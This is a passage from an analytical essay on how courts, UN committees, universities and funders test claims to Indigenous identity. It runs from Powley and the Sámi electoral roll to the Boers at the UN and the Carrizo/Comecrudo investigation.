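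In *Love v Commonwealth* in February 2020, the High Court held by four votes to three that Aboriginal people who meet the *Mabo* test are not aliens, even if they were born abroad and hold only a foreign citizenship, so the government cannot deport them as aliens. One of the two men in the case held native title as a member of the Gunggari people and met the test. The majority could not agree on whether the other man did. Chief Justice Kiefel dissented, partly because she thought that letting a group's decision about its own members limit the state's power would amount to a sovereignty that *Mabo* had rejected.

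Canada's Supreme Court set out its test for belonging to a Métis community in *R v Powley* (2003). Steve Powley and his son Roddy had shot a moose without a licence near Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, in 1993, and claimed a right to hunt for food as Métis. The Métis are peoples of mixed First Nations and European descent who developed their own customs and identity. The Court first found that a distinct Métis community had existed in the area before European control took hold, and that a present-day community continued it. It then considered whether the Powleys belonged to that community and found that they did.

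*Powley* also explains what evidence counts. A claimant's self-identification may have varied over time, but it must not be recent. Somebody who starts calling himself Métis to obtain a hunting right does not qualify. The ancestral link can be by birth, adoption or other means, and no minimum share of "blood" is required. A membership card from a Métis political organisation is not enough by itself to show that the community accepts the claimant. Long participation in the community's culture and customs is better evidence.

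Each of the three conditions prevents a different mistake. Descent excludes someone who learns the language, moves to the valley and sincerely feels Tarrin but has no Tarrin ancestors. Self-identification stops officials from assigning people to a group they don't want to belong to. Combined with the timing rule in *Powley*, it also excludes people who first claim an identity when it becomes useful. Group acceptance excludes someone whose only connection to the group is a documented ancestor. Daniel, whose only evidence is a family story, fails on acceptance and probably on descent. Ruth would pass all three if a judge simply accepted the River Nation's claim to be a people, which is why the order of questions in *Powley* matters.

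### Sandra Lovelace and the Tobique Reserve

Sandra Lovelace was born a Maliseet Indian and lived with her parents on the Tobique Reserve in eastern Canada. In May 1970 she married a man who was not Indian and lost her legal Indian status under Canada's Indian Act, which let Indian men who married non-Indian women keep theirs. When the marriage ended, Lovelace returned to the reserve with her children but had no right to live there. The band council did not evict her, but her side said this was only because some band members had threatened to defend her by force. The council refused her a new house because it gave priority to registered Indians.

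Lovelace complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Canada replied that it had to define who was an Indian because only Indians had the right to use reserve land. It added that Indian families had traditionally traced legal claims through the father, and that in the nineteenth century non-Indian husbands had seemed a greater threat to the land than non-Indian wives. Lovelace disputed the claim about tradition. Between 1965 and 1978, about 510 Indian women a year married non-Indian men, as she had.

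The UN Human Rights Committee's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1984) reports a decision made in July 1981. The Covenant had bound Canada only since August 1976, so the Committee could judge only the continuing effects of Lovelace's loss of status in 1970, not the loss itself. It relied on Article 27, which gives "persons belonging to" minorities the right to enjoy their culture together with the other members. It held that people who were born and brought up on a reserve, have kept their ties and wish to keep them must normally count as belonging, whatever the Indian Act provides. Lovelace had no Maliseet community outside Tobique in which to exercise this right, and the Committee did not think that excluding her was reasonable, or necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. It therefore found that Canada had violated Article 27.

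The Committee did not find a general right to live on a reserve. It accepted that a state may need to define who can live there, to protect the land and the people's identity, and it gave weight to the breakdown of her marriage. It did not decide whether the act discriminated by sex, but one member, Nejib Bouziri, wrote separately that the act did.

Kirchner (2018), in *Individual and Collective Self-Identification as Indigenous*, rejects the view that the case allows anyone to claim membership without the people's consent. Some readers take it that way, but the facts support Kirchner. A Canadian statute, not a Maliseet rule, excluded Lovelace. Nobody disputed where she came from, and the Committee relied on her birth, upbringing and continuing ties, not on her word alone. The decision doesn't support Daniel's claim because he has no such ties.

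But Kirchner also concludes that only Indigenous peoples can decide who their members are, which *Lovelace* does not establish. The Committee decided for itself that Lovelace belonged, without waiting for the band to confirm it. Kirchner accepts that a people must not abuse its power over membership, and that a state which hands over this power remains responsible under the Covenant for how the people uses it. So an outside body may still be able to correct a people's decision.

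### Ivan Kitok and the reindeer village

Ivan Kitok was born in 1926 into a Swedish Saami family that had herded reindeer for over a century. Sweden reserves herding for members of a *sameby* (Saami village), a legal association of herders. Kitok had lost his membership under a rule that, by his account, removed anyone who worked in another occupation for three years. The other Saami in the village of Sörkaitum refused to take him back. Under a 1971 statute, the authorities could overrule the village only for "special reasons", and in 1985 Sweden's highest administrative court found none, with two judges dissenting.

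Sweden defended the rule by arguing that the pastures could feed about 300,000 reindeer, enough to support no more than 2,500 of the country's 15,000 to 20,000 Saami. It also argued that the dispute was really between Kitok and other Saami. The Committee did not accept this, because the village was applying a Swedish statute.

In *Ivan Kitok v. Sweden* (1988), the UN Human Rights Committee expressed "grave doubts" about the result. The statute ignored objective ethnic criteria, so a man who was ethnically Saami could count as not Saami under it. Kitok had also always lived on Saami land and kept some links with the community. The Committee still found no violation. It held that a restriction on a member must have a reasonable and objective justification and be necessary for the "continued viability and welfare" of the minority as a whole. It also noted that Kitok could still graze his reindeer,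 hunt and fish, although not as of right.

The Committee attributed this standard to *Lovelace*, but *Lovelace* had referred to preserving a tribe's identity. "Welfare" is broader, and allows a people to turn someone away because there isn't enough pasture. That is defensible for a herding licence, but would be much harder to defend for membership of the Saami people, which the village neither granted nor withdrew. Kitok also complained that members received an extra vote for every 100 reindeer, so the largest owners, who had most to lose from another herd on the pasture, had most say over letting him in. The Committee did not discuss this complaint in its findings.

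### Finland's electoral roll

The Saami in Finland number about 10,000, of whom some 6,000 were registered voters when a long dispute over their electoral roll reached the UN. They elect the Sámi Parliament (Sámi is another spelling of Saami), which looks after their language and culture. Finnish authorities must negotiate with it over such matters as mining and the use of state land in the Saami homeland, though it has no veto. Under the 1995 act that governs it, a voter had to consider himself or herself Saami and meet at least one objective criterion:

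- The person, a parent or a grandparent had learned Saami as a first language.
- The person descended from somebody listed in a land, tax or population register as a mountain, forest or fishing Lapp, an old word for the Saami.
- A parent had been, or could have been, registered as a voter in Saami elections.

Group acceptance was not one of the criteria. The Saami had some control because their Parliament's election committee applied the criteria and the Parliament's board heard the first appeal, but Finland's Supreme Administrative Court had final authority.

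The Saami never accepted the Lapp criterion, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019) records their objections. The old tax applied to anyone who fished or herded in the region, including Finns, and the registers named only men. The complainants cited a mathematician's estimate that about 512,000 descendants of these taxpayers are alive, roughly fifty for every Saami in Finland. Until 2011, both the court and the Parliament treated a register entry as not enough by itself.

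In September 2011 the court ordered four people onto the roll against the Parliament's decision, giving priority to how they saw themselves. The court relied partly on the UN's racial discrimination committee, which in 2009 had called Finland's approach to defining the Saami "too restrictive". In 2012 the committee complained that the court had given too little weight to the Saami people's right to determine its own membership. The government and the Saami agreed on a reform in 2013, but the bill lacked support in Finland's parliament and the government withdrew it in March 2015.

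Hundreds of people applied to join the roll before the election that autumn. The Parliament refused many of them, and 182 appealed. On 30 September, with voting already under way, the court admitted 93. In most of these cases it stated that the person met none of the objective criteria, and relied instead on an "overall consideration" of the person's strong opinion that he or she was Saami. Finland did not dispute this before the UN Committee. After the ruling, the Sámi Parliament's board decided to hold the election again without the 93, but the court overturned that decision too in January 2016.

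Two former presidents of the Sámi Parliament, Klemetti Näkkäläjärvi and Tiina Sanila-Aikio, took separate complaints to the UN. Both had an institutional interest as well as a personal one, and Sanila-Aikio was still president when she filed hers. In her case, the UN Human Rights Committee (2019) records that two siblings with the same family history appealed, and the court admitted one and rejected the other. According to Sanila-Aikio, the only difference was how they had described their identity.

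The Committee published its findings in both cases in February 2019. It held that Finland had violated the right to take part in public affairs, both alone and read together with the right of minorities to their culture. The court had abandoned the agreed reading of the law, and its own approach did not rest on reasonable and objective criteria. The Committee also treated vote dilution as a harm to the whole people that can injure each member. It told Finland to review the criteria so that they respected Saami self-determination, but it did not order the removal of the 93 voters or rule out judicial review. In 2022 the racial discrimination committee also found against Finland (Euronews, 2022).

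### The law since 2025

Finland's parliament passed a new law by 150 votes to 27 on 19 June 2025, according to the Sámi Parliament's *The Parliament of Finland has passed the amendment*. The law, published in the official statute series Finlands författningssamling as *Lag om ändring av sametingslagen* (2025), drops the Lapp criterion. Voters must still consider themselves Saami. They now meet the objective part of the test if they, a parent, a grandparent or a great-grandparent learned Saami as a first language, or if a parent is or has been on the roll for an election held in 2027 or later.

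Under the old act, anyone the court admitted could bring in children and later descendants, none of whom needed a Saami-speaking ancestor. Because of the date in the parent rule, a parent's place on an older roll no longer counts. Existing voters, including those the court admitted, stay on the roll without applying, but only if they meet the new conditions.

Refused applicants can appeal to a new appeals board, and then to the Supreme Administrative Court only if it grants leave. Members of the election committee and the appeals board cannot stand for election or sit on the Parliament's governing board. This fixes a weakness of the old system, in which the governing board heard appeals about who could vote in the Parliament's own elections.

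The new section describes a right to be on the electoral roll, whereas the old one defined "a Sami". Eye on the Arctic's *Finland's Sámi Parliament Act reform clears key hurdle* reports that the change was deliberate. A person who fails the test loses a vote, but Finland has not officially declared that the person isn't Saami. That may be little comfort to someone whose last Saami-speaking ancestors were great-great-grandparents. Kirchner describes claimants who call themselves "Forest Sámi". If their accounts are right, their families lost the language through centuries of pressure from the majority, and a language test puts them at a disadvantage because their ancestors were assimilated.

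Paavo Riihitammela, who joined the roll through a court ruling before the 2024 repeat election, made a similar objection. He argued in The Barents Observer's *Sámi Parliament repeat election started* that language alone does not define a person's identity and that removing the tax clause would discriminate against thousands of Saami. Katermaa reported in *Anni Koivisto luopuu saamelaiskäräjien jäsenyydestään* (August 2026) that Riihitammela was to take the seat of a member leaving for a job on the Parliament's staff.

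The Saami Council's *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act* criticises the language rule as too broad. The Council, which speaks for Saami organisations, supported the reform but thinks that a great-grandparent's first language does not show a living connection to the culture. The Sámi Parliament had backed the proposal by 15 votes to 3 in 2022, so the new rule is a compromise that most Saami representatives accepted.

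### Protection or dilution?

The 2011 and 2015 rulings added only about 1.5% to the roll, but that can matter in a small electorate, where one member won a seat in 2015 with 81 votes. Sanila-Aikio estimated that at least two members owed their seats to the changes, but nobody can check this because the ballot was secret. She also blamed the rulings for making the Parliament more divided and weakening its position in negotiations over salmon fishing on the Teno river, which is even harder to prove. Olivier de Frouville, a Committee member who agreed with the result, criticised the Committee's earlier decision to admit her complaint because it did not show any significant effect on the electorate. There is stronger evidence that the rulings could have led to dilution over time, given the number of taxpayers' descendants and the rule that let in voters' children.

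The court's review certainly protected the individuals it admitted, and some of them may have been Saami whom the Parliament was wrong to refuse. The court's method could not establish whether they were, because once the court had set aside the objective criteria, it was comparing the strength of people's convictions. The case of the two siblings shows how badly such a comparison can fail.

The problem was the kind of review the court carried out. Sanila-Aikio accepted that an outside court could overturn the Parliament's decisions if they were arbitrary or discriminatory, but pointed out that this court had found no arbitrariness or discrimination in any of the 93 cases. Her standard would protect a woman whose people expelled her for marrying out, or an applicant rejected by a committee that had admitted their brother on the same facts. It would not help Daniel, because the Tarrin elders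 had a reason to reject him. The standard also requires a people to keep records and give reasons, which may burden a small community that decides by custom.

### Mexico's candidates

For the 2018 federal election, Mexico's National Electoral Institute required parties to nominate Indigenous candidates in 12 districts with large Indigenous populations. The federal electoral tribunal raised the number to 13. Because a party could meet the requirement by having any politician sign a declaration, the tribunal also replaced simple self-identification with what Mexican lawyers call "qualified" self-identification. The party had to submit evidence of a real link between the candidate and an Indigenous community in the district, for example, that the candidate had held a traditional office, taken part in community work or meetings, or represented an Indigenous association.

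In Mexico, a person who wants a court to respect their rights as an Indigenous person can still rely on self-identification. Candidates must give extra proof because a false claim by a candidate takes a seat from someone else. Voters could not be relied on to catch a false claim, since the parties choose the candidates and everyone in the district votes, whether Indigenous or not.

Qualified self-identification depends on the reliability of whoever signs the certificate. A local official may owe the party a favour, and two bodies in one village may both claim to represent it. After the 2021 election, the tribunal ordered the Institute to write proper verification rules, which the Institute issued in 2022 after consulting Indigenous communities. The rules cover which authorities can vouch for a candidate and how officials confirm that the certificate is genuine.

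### Canadian universities

For years, Canadian universities let applicants for Indigenous posts and scholarships identify themselves as Indigenous by ticking a box. Several have changed this after public disputes over the ancestry of prominent academics. The University of Saskatchewan adopted a policy in 2022 requiring these applicants to show documents, such as proof of Indian status or of citizenship in a Métis nation.

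In a case reported in November 2026, the head of an organisation that investigates disputed identities asked the Law Society of Ontario to discipline a lawyer who teaches at the University of Toronto and identifies as Anishinaabe-Canadian. According to the Canadian HR Reporter's *U of T case puts Indigenous identity fraud on HR’s radar* (2026), the complaint is that she lacks evidence of her Indigenous identity. She agrees that she has no direct evidence of the ancestry, which she believes came through her grandmother, but says she had an understanding of the culture and has never received a benefit or position reserved for Indigenous people. The complaint is an allegation, and missing proof of ancestry does not establish that she lied.

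Her point about benefits is relevant to how much proof an employer can reasonably demand. Nicole Chanderpaul, an employment lawyer interviewed for the article, considers a false statement more serious if the employer relied on it in hiring, especially if the post was meant for Indigenous candidates. The Ontario Human Rights Commission advises employers to obtain confirmation for such posts even when a candidate identifies as Indigenous and has lived experience of that identity. It also wants them to adapt the check to the position and avoid questioning every Indigenous employee or marginalising people further.

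Documents are quick to check, but many record government decisions. If Lovelace had applied for a reserved post in 1975, she could not have shown Indian status, although she had grown up on a reserve. *Acting Indian* (Pind, Gray and colleagues, 2026) examines how First Nations can reconcile their own ideas of citizenship with the Indian Act, as Canada moves to amend it again. A letter from the people concerned is better evidence of belonging than a federal card, provided that the people's own rules are fair.

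### People whom the group turns away

Tribal membership rules are not always fair. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a rule much like the Canadian one. The Pueblo, in New Mexico, admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez's children had grown up in the Pueblo and still could not become members. The Court held that federal judges had no authority to hear her case, because Congress had left such disputes to the tribes. The ruling protected the Pueblo's self-government, but it left her children no way to challenge the rule outside the Pueblo.

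Descent rules can shut out people who have belonged for generations. The Cherokee Nation once held black slaves, and in an 1866 treaty it gave the freed slaves and their descendants the rights of citizens. In 2007 Cherokee voters limited citizenship to people descended from those listed as Indian "by blood" on an old federal roll, which excluded about 2,800 descendants of the freed slaves. A federal court ruled for the descendants in 2017 under the treaty, and in 2021 the Nation's own supreme court struck the words "by blood" from the Cherokee constitution. Outside review worked well here, partly because the judge could enforce a promise the Nation had made.

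Factions can also use the membership roll against their opponents. In the 2010s the leaders of the Nooksack, a tribe in Washington State, moved to expel about 300 members. The leaders said the members' families had never proved the required descent, while the families blamed a political feud. An outsider can't easily tell which account is right, but can at least check whether the people facing expulsion had a hearing and whether they could vote in the meantime.

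Some people have no community to accept them because the state took them from their families as children. *Bringing Them Home*, the 1997 report of an Australian national inquiry, concluded that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were forcibly removed from their families between about 1910 and 1970. In Canada, child welfare agencies placed thousands of Indigenous children with non-Indigenous families from the 1960s to the 1980s. Many grew up without knowing which people they came from, and sealed adoption files made it hard to find out. They may be able to prove descent with a DNA match or a birth record but still fail on acceptance because the elders have never met them.

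States differ in how they treat non-Indigenous people adopted into Indigenous groups. Kirchner quotes the legal scholar Hurst Hannum, who wrote in 1990 that a non-Indian adopted into an Indigenous group in the United States could not take part in federal programmes for such groups, whereas in Malaysia adoption and membership created Indigenous status.

If a government took a claimant from his family as a child, a fair examiner can treat the removal record as an explanation for his missing ties, much as Virginia's 1924 Racial Integrity Act explains the gaps in that state's records. The people he came from should have time to trace his family and decide whether to take him back. A scholarship office that gives him only a few days to get a letter from them will turn him away because of the removal.

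## How groups and individuals respond when the status brings benefits

When people see that a status brings benefits, some change how they describe themselves. An examiner may see only that a group whose members' grandparents never called themselves Indigenous now uses the term before a court or a foundation. The group could be lying, but there are at least three other possible reasons for the change.

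### Four explanations for the same claim

Suppose that a hundred people from one valley form an association and declare that they are an Indigenous people. From outside, any of these could be going on:

- **Deception.** They know that the story is false, or that they have no grounds for it, and tell it for what it brings.
- **Honest error.** They believe a family story that is wrong, such as the Cherokee great-grandmother whom many American families remember and no record shows.
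- **Recovery.** Their grandparents hid an Indigenous identity because it was dangerous or shameful, and the grandchildren now feel safe enough to state it.
- **Wording for the forum.** The people and its history are real, but it describes itself in terms that its audience understands and rewards.

The timing of a claim is weak evidence of whether it is honest, because the law that creates a benefit often also removes the danger of identifying as Indigenous. A family that hid for safety may therefore come forward in the same decade as an impostor. Evidence from before the benefit existed is much better. If a priest listed the grandparents as Indian and a later official listed them as white, the family may well have been hiding its ancestry, especially if the region had a law like Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924. A mistaken family story can also predate the benefit, but the records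 contradict it, and even relatives with nothing to gain repeat it. People who made an honest mistake will often amend the claim when they see the records, though pride or a career may stop them. Concealed sponsors, invented documents and accounts that change whenever somebody checks them suggest deception.

An examiner can recognise a true claim that a group has worded to suit its forum by comparing what the group tells different audiences. If the facts about land, ancestors and institutions stay the same and only the vocabulary changes, the group is describing its history in legal terms.

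*Articulating Indigenous Identity in Indonesia* (2000), by the anthropologist Tania Murray Li, compares two groups in Central Sulawesi. The people around Lake Lindu faced a hydroelectric dam that would have displaced them. With help from activists, they presented themselves as an Indigenous people with a customary territory and knowledge of how to look after it. The Lauje hill people were poorer and in some ways closer to the popular picture of a tribe, but made no such claim. They had no comparable threat to unite them and no allies looking for an Indigenous people to support.

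Li calls what happened at Lindu "articulation", a term she took from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall. It means both putting something into words and joining things together, in this case a local history and an international category. In her view, a group's self-identification as Indigenous is neither natural and inevitable nor simply invented. The Lindu claim was strategic in the sense that a dam and an audience shaped it, but the villages and the customary land were there before the dam. Her comparison also shows that a group's silence is poor evidence that it has no claim to being Indigenous, since the Lauje might have had as good a case.

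*The concept of indigeneity* (2006), a debate among anthropologists, reports that the San leader John Hardbattle took trance dancers with him to important meetings with government officials in Botswana. The San deliberately used their culture to win recognition, but they did not make it up, so an official would have been wrong to dismiss the dancers as merely performers.

### The Boers in Geneva

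In the 1990s a delegation of Boers, Afrikaans-speaking white South Africans, asked the UN to treat them as an Indigenous people. This has become a standard example of what goes wrong when anyone may claim the status, but people who cite it disagree about when and where it happened.

In New Humanist's *Return of the native*, the anthropologist Adam Kuper reports that the first meeting of a UN forum of Indigenous peoples, in 1996, ejected the Boers. The abstract of a book version by Kuper names the Working Group on Indigenous Populations and gives no year. Barnard (2008), in *Kalahari revisionism, Vienna and the 'indigenous peoples' debate*, confirms that the body was the Working Group. The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues did not open until May 2002.

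Sources closer to the event support 1995. Koch (1995), in *Rightwingers hijack indigenous indaba*, reported on 26 May that an "Africa Indigenous People's Council" would hold a rally four days later to prepare resolutions for the Geneva meeting. The telephone numbers on its invitations belonged to the Pretoria offices of the Afrikaner Volksfront, a far-right group that wanted a Boer homeland. Kemp (2014) is a tract arguing that the Boers are an Indigenous people. Its author says it began as a submission to the UN in Geneva in June 1995. The Working Group normally met in late July, so "June" may be a mistake or the date the submission was written.

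The Boers therefore probably attended in the summer of 1995. Some may also have attended in 1996, or in 1994, when Indigenous delegates were already complaining about participants who did not belong. The reported ejection is harder to believe, because Daes, who chaired those sessions, insisted that the group turned no one away for not being Indigenous. Delegates certainly challenged the Boers, and people retelling the story may have turned a challenge into an expulsion.

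Daes's four factors, published in 1996, exclude the Boers on only one point. The Boers keep up a distinct culture, with their own language and churches. They identify themselves as a distinct group, and others recognise them as one. *Indigenous “Africans” and transnational “Pan-Netherlanders”* (Furlong, 2012) reports that Jacob Zuma, shortly before he became president in 2009, told Afrikaner leaders that people regarded them as an indigenous African tribe. The Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization had admitted the Afrikaners as members the year before, with support from its African bloc.

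Daes's subjugation factor is more awkward to apply. Britain conquered the two Boer republics in 1902, after a war in which some 28,000 Boers, most of them children, died in British camps. Past subjugation is enough for Daes, so the Boers meet the factor if it is read literally. Nothing in it excludes a group that then spent decades running a state that dispossessed its neighbours, though it seems perverse to count past subjugation in such a group's favour.

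The remaining criterion is priority in time. The Dutch settlement at the Cape dates from 1652 and the Boer republics from the nineteenth century, when Khoekhoe, San, Sotho, Tswana and other peoples were already using the land. The Boers arrived before most of the British, but that doesn't make them the first occupants of any land they claimed.

The African Commission's list does not require a group to have occupied its territory first, but it still excludes the Boers because it requires present subjugation or exclusion. White South Africans lost control of the government in 1994, but they kept most of their land and remained much richer than the majority. A lenient judge who ignored who came first and accepted past suffering as sufficient would have no grounds to refuse the Boers.

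The name of the Boer front organisation was misleading, but the Boers hid nothing about their ancestry. They argued openly, for plainly political reasons, about what "Indigenous" should mean, so the dispute could be settled only by applying a criterion for who counts as Indigenous.

### The Rehoboth Basters

The rally's official convenor was J.G.A. Diergaardt, leader of the Rehoboth Basters of Namibia, whose claim is much harder to reject than the Boers'. Koch warned that the white right could exploit the real grievances of many of the invited minorities.

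The Basters descend mainly from Khoekhoe women and European men on the frontier of the Cape Colony. *On the Discrimination of the Rehoboth Basters* (Peeters 1993), a file their lawyer prepared for the Working Group, gives their own account of their history. The community formed near the Orange River at the end of the eighteenth century. In 1868 one congregation decided to leave the colony, and its leader, Hermanus van Wyk, negotiated with Nama and Herero rulers for a place to live. In the early 1870s the Basters settled at Rehoboth, south of today's capital, Windhoek. By 1993 about 35,000 of them lived in an area of some 14,000 square kilometres.

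The Basters' institutions are unusually well documented. Their constitution of January 1872 provided for an elected *Kaptein* (chief), a council and a parliament. It required a stranger who wanted citizenship to serve six months on trial, during which any citizen could object. Germany recognised the Basters' rights and their own courts in a treaty of 1885. They rebelled against the Germans in 1915. They rebelled again in 1925, under South African rule, when a majority rejected an agreement that they thought limited their self-government. After Namibia became independent in 1990, the new state took over their communal land as public property and made English the only official language.

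The Basters meet several of Daes's factors, with a distinct culture, a long record of identifying as a separate community, recognition from others, and a history of losing land and self-government. As with the Boers, the problem is priority in time, because Nama people lived at Rehoboth before them. Peeters avoids this problem by measuring from the start of German rule, arguing that the Basters are Indigenous because they already had their own laws at Rehoboth by then.

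Article 1 of Convention 169 would support him if Namibia had ratified the treaty. The Basters were in Namibia when Germany colonised it, and their council is older than the colony. The Boers could try the same argument about the British conquest, but with less success, because they had come to their territory as colonisers. The Basters were also colonists of a sort, but they had moved away from an expanding settler society that did not treat them as equals, and they negotiated their entry into Namibia.

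Diergaardt and others later took a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, which decided it in July 2000. The Committee found that Namibia had discriminated against Afrikaans speakers by telling officials not to answer them in Afrikaans, even when they could. It rejected the Basters' land claim because, although they had been at Rehoboth for some 125 years, it did not think their relationship with the land had produced a distinctive culture. The Committee applied minority rights and did not decide whether the Basters were an Indigenous people.

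Peeters tailored his account to his audience. He accused Namibia of violating every article of a declaration that was still a draft, and he said little about who lived at Rehoboth before 1870. But his account rests mainly on laws and treaties far older than any benefit from the UN, so it is mostly a true history retold in the language of Indigenous rights. Whether that history makes the Basters Indigenous depends on which arrival counts, and reasonable people could disagree about that. The Basters' alliance with the Volksfront reflects badly on them, but it is not evidence about what happened in 1872.

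### The new Métis groups of eastern Canada

After the 2003 *Powley* judgment gave Métis people a way to claim hunting rights, dozens of organisations in Quebec and the Atlantic provinces declared that they too represented Métis communities. The number of people in Quebec who identified as Métis in the census rose from about 28,000 in 2006 to about 69,000 in 2016, a far larger increase than births could explain.

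Darryl Leroux, a Canadian scholar of French descent, examined these claims in *Distorted Descent* (2019). He read genealogy forums and the family trees that members and their lawyers had put forward, and found three ways people claimed Indigenous ancestry. The most common was to trace a direct line to one Indigenous woman who lived in the 1600s. Others claimed it through a relative who was not their ancestor. Still others reclassified a French woman as Indigenous, sometimes despite good evidence that she was born in France.

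The real ancestors establish little. At about thirty years to a generation, a woman born in the 1640s is about twelve generations back from a person born around 2000. That person's family tree has 4,096 places at that level (2 to the power of 12), and she fills one of them, or a few if the lines cross. Because the colony was small at first, the same women appear in the trees of a great many French-descended Quebecers, including Leroux. Much of the province would qualify as Métis if one such ancestor were enough.

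Leroux also traced the founding of one large organisation in the Saguenay and Lac-Saint-Jean region to people who had campaigned against a land agreement with the Innu, the First Nation there. As non-Indigenous residents, they had opposed Indigenous hunting and land rights, and then they claimed such rights for themselves.

The groups reply that Leroux reduces identity to fractions of ancestry, which Indigenous peoples themselves reject. They argue that their communities stayed hidden because being "sauvage" was shameful, and that priests recorded mixed families as French. They also argue that the Métis of the western prairies should not have exclusive use of the word "Métis". They can cite *Daniels v Canada* (2016), in which the Supreme Court accepted that "Métis" can be a general term for people of mixed ancestry. Sébastien Malette, Michel Bouchard and Guillaume Marcotte have published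 historical evidence for a Métis community in the Outaouais, in western Quebec, and that evidence deserves a separate answer.

The objection about fractions has some merit, since a remote ancestor neither proves nor disproves that a community exists. But the groups still need other evidence of the community. Ghislain Corneau tried to do this when he claimed a Métis right to keep a hunting cabin on public land in the Saguenay. Quebec's Superior Court found in 2015 that he had not proved a historic Métis community in the region, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. Courts in New Brunswick and Nova Scotia have rejected similar claims. *Daniels* doesn't help these groups much, because it concerned which government is responsible for Métis people, not who holds hunting rights.

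Other Indigenous organisations have also objected to the new groups. In 2018 the Mi'kmaw chiefs of Nova Scotia and the Métis National Council, which represents the western Métis, agreed to work together against them. Both have something to lose if others share their rights, but their objection is consistent with what the courts found. None of this shows that the new groups' ordinary members are lying. Many probably found a real ancestor on a website and believed an organisation that told them this ancestor made them Indigenous.

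### The Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe of Texas

The most detailed recent investigation is *The climate movement gave this Texas tribe millions and a global platform* (Ahtone, 2026), about a South Texas group that has neither federal nor state recognition. Tristan Ahtone, who is Kiowa, published it in August in Grist, an American environmental magazine where he is editor-at-large. ICT News republished it in full, although the article criticises ICT's own coverage of the group.

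The Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe of Texas has campaigned against gas terminals, the border wall and SpaceX. Its chairman, Juan Mancias, says that his grandfather, a chief, led 29 families about 600 miles north from the Rio Grande in the 1940s. He says they passed as Mexican farmworkers there, while his family secretly kept the language and history alive. Such recoveries have happened, but most historians have held that the Carrizo and Comecrudo ceased to exist as distinct societies by the late 1800s, and the two names were Spanish labels for many separate bands.

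Mancias relies on what he says is an 1871 railway survey report that he found in the files of the Texas Railroad Commission. He says it records an old man's testimony about a massacre in 1801 that killed more than 300 of his people. According to ICT News, searches of the state archives found no such report. The Commission dates from 1891, and no railway reached the area until nearly a decade after the supposed survey. The report names two counties that did not yet exist, and none of the people in it appear in the military and genealogical databases that Grist checked. Mancias has given several dates for the discovery, from the late 1980s to 2005, and would not share the document.

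Grist also traced the family through Texan and Mexican records from the mid-eighteenth century onwards. It found at least three Indigenous ancestors, born between about 1770 and 1800, among the 64 to 128 people in those generations of the family tree. So he does have Indigenous ancestry, roughly 2 to 5 percent. But according to the records it is on his mother's side, whereas he claims it through his father's. These ancestors probably came from the mountains of north-eastern Mexico, not the Rio Grande delta.

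The membership figures are erratic too. Mancias put membership at 352 in 2002, 17,000 in 2017, 2,500 in 2021 and 30,000 in 2026. Recruiting lost relatives could explain some growth, but it's hard to see how a community that knew its own members could shrink by 14,500 and then grow twelvefold.

Many institutions relied on the claim or made it more credible without checking it. The group has raised more than $5 million since 2019 from funders including the Schmidt Family Foundation. The Sierra Club gave it nearly $200,000. The group bought about 23 acres along a planned pipeline route. The World Monuments Fund described a burial site near Brownsville as the group's traditional territory. Two French banks withdrew from American oil and gas projects after a campaign in which Mancias was a leading figure.

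The UN Environment Programme accredited the group as an observer, one of only four Indigenous-focused organisations from the United States with that status. A spokesperson told Grist that the agency respects self-identification, does not examine ancestry or historical continuity, and does not endorse the claims of those it accredits. Outsiders have nonetheless treated the accreditation as evidence of Indigenous identity. Even *Texas ‘ghost tribe’ rakes in millions of dollars* (Hughes, 2026), a sceptical introduction to a Native radio programme on the investigation, describes Mancias as "recognized by the U.N."

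Peer challenge was weak here as well. The guidelines for Indigenous participants at the agency recommend taking complaints first to one or both co-chairs of their group. One co-chair is Frankie Orona, whose organisation, the Society of Native Nations, is the tribe's closest ally in international work. The agency says complainants can go to the other co-chair or directly to its staff. Andrea Carmen of the International Indian Treaty Council told Grist that no one knows every people from every region, and that delegates don't want to exclude anyone unfairly.

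Mancias told Grist "I didn't make it up" about the railway report, and suggested that officials might have altered or removed it. He rejects federal recognition as colonial, though he wrote to the government in 1998 to announce a petition and updated the file in 2016. He did not respond to a detailed list of the findings. Some funders defended their grants without defending the claim. Katie Redford of the Equation Campaign said that her organisation had funded effective opposition to fossil fuels, not an identity, and that a funder has no business auditing anyone's bloodline. That is a fair defence of a grant to fight a pipeline, but it is less convincing for institutions that publicly called the land the tribe's own.

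Grist's investigation makes Mancias's claim to a hereditary Carrizo/Comecrudo chieftainship very doubtful, but it doesn't establish deception. The group registered as a nonprofit in 1999 and reported less than $50,000 a year from 2012 to 2018, so Mancias made his claim for two decades before it brought in much money. That fits sincere belief in a family story better than a scheme for money. The railway document is harder to explain as an honest mistake, but Grist did not find out who wrote it. Grist also overstates the case when it says that international bodies agree on a test of unbroken political continuity. The UN Declaration contains no such test, and the UN Environment Programme told Grist that it applies none.

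The group might have been able to defend a more modest claim. A profile in the Texas Observer describes the group as families "with differing claims to Indigenous roots" who officially reconstituted themselves in the early 1990s. That would make it an association of descendants, which is legitimate but does not have the rights of a people.

The neighbouring Karankawa show why an examiner should not treat "extinct" as conclusive. Textbooks long declared them gone, but the historian Tim Seiter, whose work is the subject of SMU's *Karankawa Myth-Busting*, argues that they survive. The Karankawa Tribe of Texas' *Official Karankawa Reconnection Statement* (2023) says that some members knew their ancestry from old official records and others from oral history, and it urges enquirers to trace their genealogy first. Tracing genealogy is better practice than relying on a paper nobody can see, but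 surviving descendants do not prove that today's organisation continues the historical people. Mancias dismisses the Karankawa group as latecomers who followed a fad.

### What economists have measured

Case studies can show that benefits attract claims, but not how strongly people in general respond. The economists Francisca Antman and Brian Duncan tried to measure this with American census data. The surveys ask about ancestry and race separately, so a person can report American Indian ancestry without giving American Indian as a race. This lets Antman and Duncan examine how people with the same reported ancestry change their answers about race when a policy changes the incentives.

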